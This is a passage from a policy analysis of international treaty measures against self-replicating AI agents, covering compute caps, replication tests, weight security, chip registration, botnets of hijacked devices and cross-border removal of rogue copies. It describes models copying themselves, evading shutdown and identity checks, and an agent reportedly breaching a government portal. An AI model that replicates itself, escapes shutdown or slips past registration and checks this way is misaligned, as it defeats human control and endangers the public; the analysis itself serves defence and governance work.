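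The claim that **replication makes other dangers worse** has better support. An agent that can carry out major cyberattacks, deceive people or help make weapons is more dangerous if nobody can switch it off. If the agent can replicate, an incident that its developer could otherwise end in an hour might go on for months.

If replicating agents are dangerous only when the same model has another dangerous ability, that can justify a global cap, but not necessarily one set where replication begins. Let C₁ be the training compute at which models can replicate and C₂ the compute at which they acquire the other ability. The cap only has to be below the higher of the two. For example, if C₁ were 10^24 FLOP and C₂ were 10^26, a cap just below 10^26 would prevent the combination and leave most current models legal. A lower cap would add protection only if the drafters doubted their estimate of C₂,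 or expected small replicating agents to obtain a larger model trained before the treaty. Both are realistic concerns, so a margin would still be sensible. If the other ability is catastrophic without replication, as help with a biological weapon might be, C₂ should determine the cap even if C₁ is higher.

**Replication is an early warning.** To copy itself, an agent has to complete a long task, handle errors and use computers well, so success suggests that a model may soon be able to do other things that need those skills. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 was a warning of this kind. Such a warning gives governments a reason to test models more often, improve their defences while the agents are still easy to remove, and perhaps prepare measures other than a cap. It doesn't justify forbidding every model that can replicate, because on this view the harm comes from later, more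 capable systems.

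## What would an agreement need besides a training limit?

A cap on new training leaves every open-weight model that has passed a replication test in circulation, because nobody can recall a file that people have downloaded. An agreement would also need replication tests below the cap, rules on releasing and guarding weights, checks on who rents computing power, safer household devices, and a way to remove copies from several countries at once. MIRI's draft would make states register large groups of chips to catch secret training, but this would miss most small copies. No treaty draft provides for a joint response to a runaway agent. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would at most carry a warning.

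### The models that people already have

At least nine open-weight models have made working copies of themselves in end-to-end tests. The smallest, Qwen2.5 14B, takes up about 7 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a memory stick. Miotti would ban developing, possessing or using models above his limit, which would make it illegal to keep Qwen2.5 14B. Inspectors would have to search private computers to enforce that ban. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the tools governments would need for a halt and warn that controlling a model may be impossible once its weights have spread.

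A cap can keep the danger from growing, but defenders will still have to deal with today's replicators. One of these, Qwen3.6-27B, has already reached level two, and better scaffolding could make agents built on such models more capable.

### Six measures and the gaps they close

Barnett and colleagues grade many possible measures by technical readiness. "High" means there is no technical obstacle, "medium" means the measure needs significant further work, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

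| Measure | Gap it closes | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replication tests below the cap | Lawful models that can replicate | Medium |
| Rules on releasing weights | New replicators that anyone can download | High |
| Security for stored weights | Theft of closed models, including old ones | Medium |
| Identity checks on rented computing | Copies that rent chips or hosted models | Not graded |
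| Registration of chip clusters | Secret training | Medium |
| Hardening of household devices | Copies on hardware that no register covers | Not graded |

Replication tests would cover models like Qwen3.6-35B, which reached level two and may have been trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Barnett and colleagues use autonomous replication as their example of a capability that could require a developer to stop or to tighten security. Such a rule would be fairly easy to add to the MIRI draft, because the draft's agency could already demand saved versions of any model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP.

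That arrangement would not last indefinitely. Qwen2.5 14B used about 160 times as much compute as the level where monitoring starts. If the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor of 3 each year after its release in September 2024, then from about spring 2029 somebody could train an equally capable model without any test. At a factor of 6, the date would be mid-2027.

Testing achieves little if the developer may then publish the weights, so a treaty would have to forbid the release of models that pass the test at the chosen level. The ban needs no new technology, but it has to bind every country with a capable laboratory, since a single release would defeat it. It would also hinder safety research. Fudan's researchers deliberately tested models they could run themselves, and under the ban they would need the developer's permission. Barnett and colleagues give a "low" grade to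 more permissive alternatives, such as models that nobody can fine-tune or that run only on particular hardware.

Securing stored weights matters most for closed models that already exist. Claude Opus 4.6 was far better than any open-weight model at breaking into computers and installing a copy. A cap on new training would not stop someone, or the model itself, from stealing its weights.

Identity checks would apply to agents that pay for their computing. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, online financial services and freelance websites should verify their customers, or at least confirm they are human. Models failed a simulated bank check in the first RepliBench tests, but newer ones may pass. A check also fails if the agent uses a stolen account or has a human accomplice. Governments have already begun to regulate rented computing for other reasons. On November 16 the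 US Commerce Department restricted the advanced chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. To apply such a rule, a data centre has to know who its customers are, but not whether a person or an agent is using the account.

Household devices need different treatment, because a hijacked TV box has no customer to check. A treaty could require manufacturers to protect new devices with a login and provide security updates for a stated number of years. It could also require internet providers to quarantine infected devices. New standards would take effect slowly. If owners replaced a fifth of the remaining old boxes each year, about half would still be in use after three years. But these measures also work against ordinary botnets, so they would be worth having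 even if no AI system spread this way.

### Would the copies have to be registered?

The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website applies to "covered chip clusters", which are sets of AI chips with more total computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, have connections between machines that add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on tasks together over a network. States would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities, and would have to update a register of each chip's type and location at least every 90 days. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are.

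MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a weakness in this definition. Someone could hide thousands of chips in small groups, each below the limit, and train one model across all of them over the internet. The draft already banned this, but the owner of any one group could deny taking part. In April 2026, MIRI added a second test, under which a cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of combined memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulation, the change nearly doubles the cost of secret frontier training and requires five times as many sites.

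The table applies both tests to machines that could run the copies discussed earlier, if they stood alone.

| Hardware | Memory | Speed, in H100s | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 running Qwen3.6-27B | 80 GB | 1 | No |
| Two H100s running Qwen3.5-122B | 160 GB | 2 | No |
| Ten H100s running GLM-5.2 at 8 bits | 800 GB | 10 | No |
| Nineteen H100s running GLM-5.2 at 16 bits | 1,520 GB | 19 | Yes, on both tests |
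| Fifteen TV boxes running Gemma4-26B-A4B | 60 GB | 0.0003 | No |
| Two million TV boxes | Up to 8 million GB | 40 | Only if they count as one cluster of AI chips |

The memory test doesn't change the answer in any row. It could matter for botnets of intermediate size, since just over 320 boxes with 4 GB each would exceed 1,280 GB, while matching the speed of 16 H100s would take 800,000 boxes. But a TV box's processor hardly fits the draft's definition of an AI chip, MIRI explains the new limit in terms of high-bandwidth memory, which these boxes don't have, and whoever hijacks a botnet won't register it anyway.

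A limit low enough to cover a single small copy would be impractical because it would also cover many laptops. Barnett and colleagues grade monitoring of consumer hardware "low."

Registration would still help against copies in large data centres. Inspectors there would look for forbidden training, since running a model is allowed, but to do so they could ask operators to declare what their chips are doing and rerun some of the work to check. An undeclared copy might show up as a mismatch, so a treaty could extend these inspections to unauthorised agents without a new system. Powerful chips outside registered facilities would be fairly scarce, so responders could also use the register to decide where to look for the larger copies.

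### Removing copies from several countries

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication as being at the edge of what organisations that deploy agents can handle. A company may think it has shut an agent down while copies keep running elsewhere, and in an open environment no one has the authority to order a shutdown everywhere. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into containment and neutralisation. Containment stops the spread by acting on the data centres, networks and power the system depends on, and neutralisation removes what is left. If governments lift the restrictions before finding the dormant copies, the incident can start again.

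For copies in several countries, this would require:

- a warning within hours, with enough technical detail for others to recognise the agent
- a way to trace copies to physical machines, which Barnett and colleagues think could prove very difficult or impossible
- a legal power in each country to disconnect those machines at another country's request
- restrictions that stay in place everywhere until searches for dormant copies are finished
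- regular exercises, since officials would have little time to learn during an incident

The growth model from the previous section shows why one uncooperative country matters. Suppose each copy makes a new one every four days on average, and that copies survive for two days where governments act quickly and ten days where they don't. A copy then leaves 0.5 new ones on average in a fast country and 2.5 in a slow one. If new copies land at random and a share f of suitable machines is in slow countries, the average number of successors is:

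R = 0.5 × (1 − f) + 2.5 × f = 0.5 + 2f

The population grows when R is above 1, which happens once f exceeds a quarter. If copies mostly stay in the country where they start, even one small refuge could sustain the population and be a source of new copies after everyone else had removed their copies.

The MIRI draft allows inspections at short notice, but a majority of its Executive Council has to approve each one, and the country concerned has 24 hours to grant access. One copy of Qwen3.6-27B would become about 9,200 in that time if it kept up the rate that would produce 96 copies in twelve hours and never ran out of suitable targets. The inspections and the draft's Protective Actions, which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware, are also both for activities that raise the risk of superintelligence. They probably wouldn't cover an agent running a small model that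 people may lawfully use.

Miotti's proposal comes closer. It would require each country to develop and regularly test an emergency plan to stop dangerous models from spreading, and it would set up a hotline between national leaders. But his example of stopping the spread, cutting off customers' online access to a model, would not stop an open-weight one. The plans are also national, so no country would have to act when another asked.

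The US-China channel is even less developed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents after the September summit. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says the two countries would likely use it if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to systems in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

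In November, before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for the two sides to alert each other, and said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He reported that at the meeting itself they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* adds that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI in general.

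Even a working channel would provide only warnings, and only between two governments. Palisade's chain of copies spanned four countries, and three of them, Canada, Finland and India, would not be on the channel. Australia, which says an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, would not be either.

A treaty could also include what Gruetzemacher calls circuit-breakers, automatic measures prepared in advance and designed for a quick reset, like the halts that stop trading on a falling stock market. He proposes them for accidents, and a slower, authorised escalation for systems that actively resist. A replicating agent could require both, because it can copy itself while officials are still deciding how to respond. Governments could abuse the power to have machines in another country switched off, for example by calling a rival's lawful service a rogue agent, so parties would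 have to agree beforehand on what evidence a request needs. The drastic measures in this literature, such as cutting electricity over a wide area, would do far more harm than the kind of botnet seen so far.

### When could the cap be raised?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how a compute limit should end. He surveys arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. He recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when development can safely continue. If the parties couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

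Some of this suits a replication cap badly. At 10^24 FLOP, a country outside the treaty wouldn't need a new data centre, because 1,000 H100s at half their peak speed could finish the run in about 23 days. Leaving the treaty to keep up would make little sense, since training a second replicator wouldn't remove the first. A fixed limit would also loosen over time, because better methods that make training compute 3 times as effective each year would make it 243 times as effective over the five years.

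A few years without incidents would not justify raising the cap either. Finke calls the absence of incidents weak evidence, and it is weaker still for replication, because a working cap keeps capable new models from being trained, so nobody can observe what they would have done. At the other extreme, Miotti would lift the limit once an international agency had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. That is far more evidence than is needed to address the risk of self-copying.

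One kind of direct evidence would be tests showing that models above the cap can't replicate at the level the treaty is meant to prevent. The MIRI draft allows its Executive Council to authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations by a two-thirds vote, so inspectors could train such a model under guard and test it with the best available scaffolding. If it failed all of ten test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a copy that made ten attempts would leave 2.6 successors on average. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, inspectors would need about 300 test runs without a success. Ten attempts would then leave no more than 0.1 successors on average.

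The other kind is evidence that defenders can remove copies faster than the stronger models make them. Exercises with harmless test programs could measure how quickly countries find and disconnect infected machines, and the treaty could require R to stay well below 1 for models at the proposed new limit. Even then, the parties would do better to raise the cap first for models whose weights stay under guard, because they could reverse that decision if it proved wrong.

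Finke mentions an alternative that would need no such conditions, which is to ban systems that can replicate autonomously, regardless of how much compute they used. He prefers a compute limit for now because nobody has defined capability levels in a way that holds up against developers trying to evade them.

### The package with and without a cap

The best argument for leaving out the cap is that defenders have to cope with replicators anyway, because the nine models are already in circulation. The most useful measures are therefore those that make every agent, old or new, easier to remove, such as securing devices, checking customers and rehearsing shutdowns. A country that takes these measures alone still gets some benefit, whereas a training cap fails if one capable country stays out. The measures also don't require countries to forgo models, or drafters to know how much compute replication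 takes. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is politically achievable, unlike a pause, and can begin at once. The politics of 2026 support his view so far. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

The best argument for adding a training cap to rules on testing, release and security is that those rules depend on every developer succeeding every time. A single failure can't be undone, whereas a model that was never trained can't leak. Suppose every model above 10^26 FLOP has an independent 1% chance that its weights get out. With the 30 or so models expected by the start of 2027, the chance of at least one leak is 26%. With the 200 expected by the start of 2030, it is 87%. A cap at 10^26 that took effect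 in 2027 would keep the chance near 26% and give defenders time to prepare for a fixed set of models instead of a new one every few months. This argument gives little support to a cap at 10^24, because developers deliberately publish the weights of many models of that size, and a release rule could stop that without forbidding the training.
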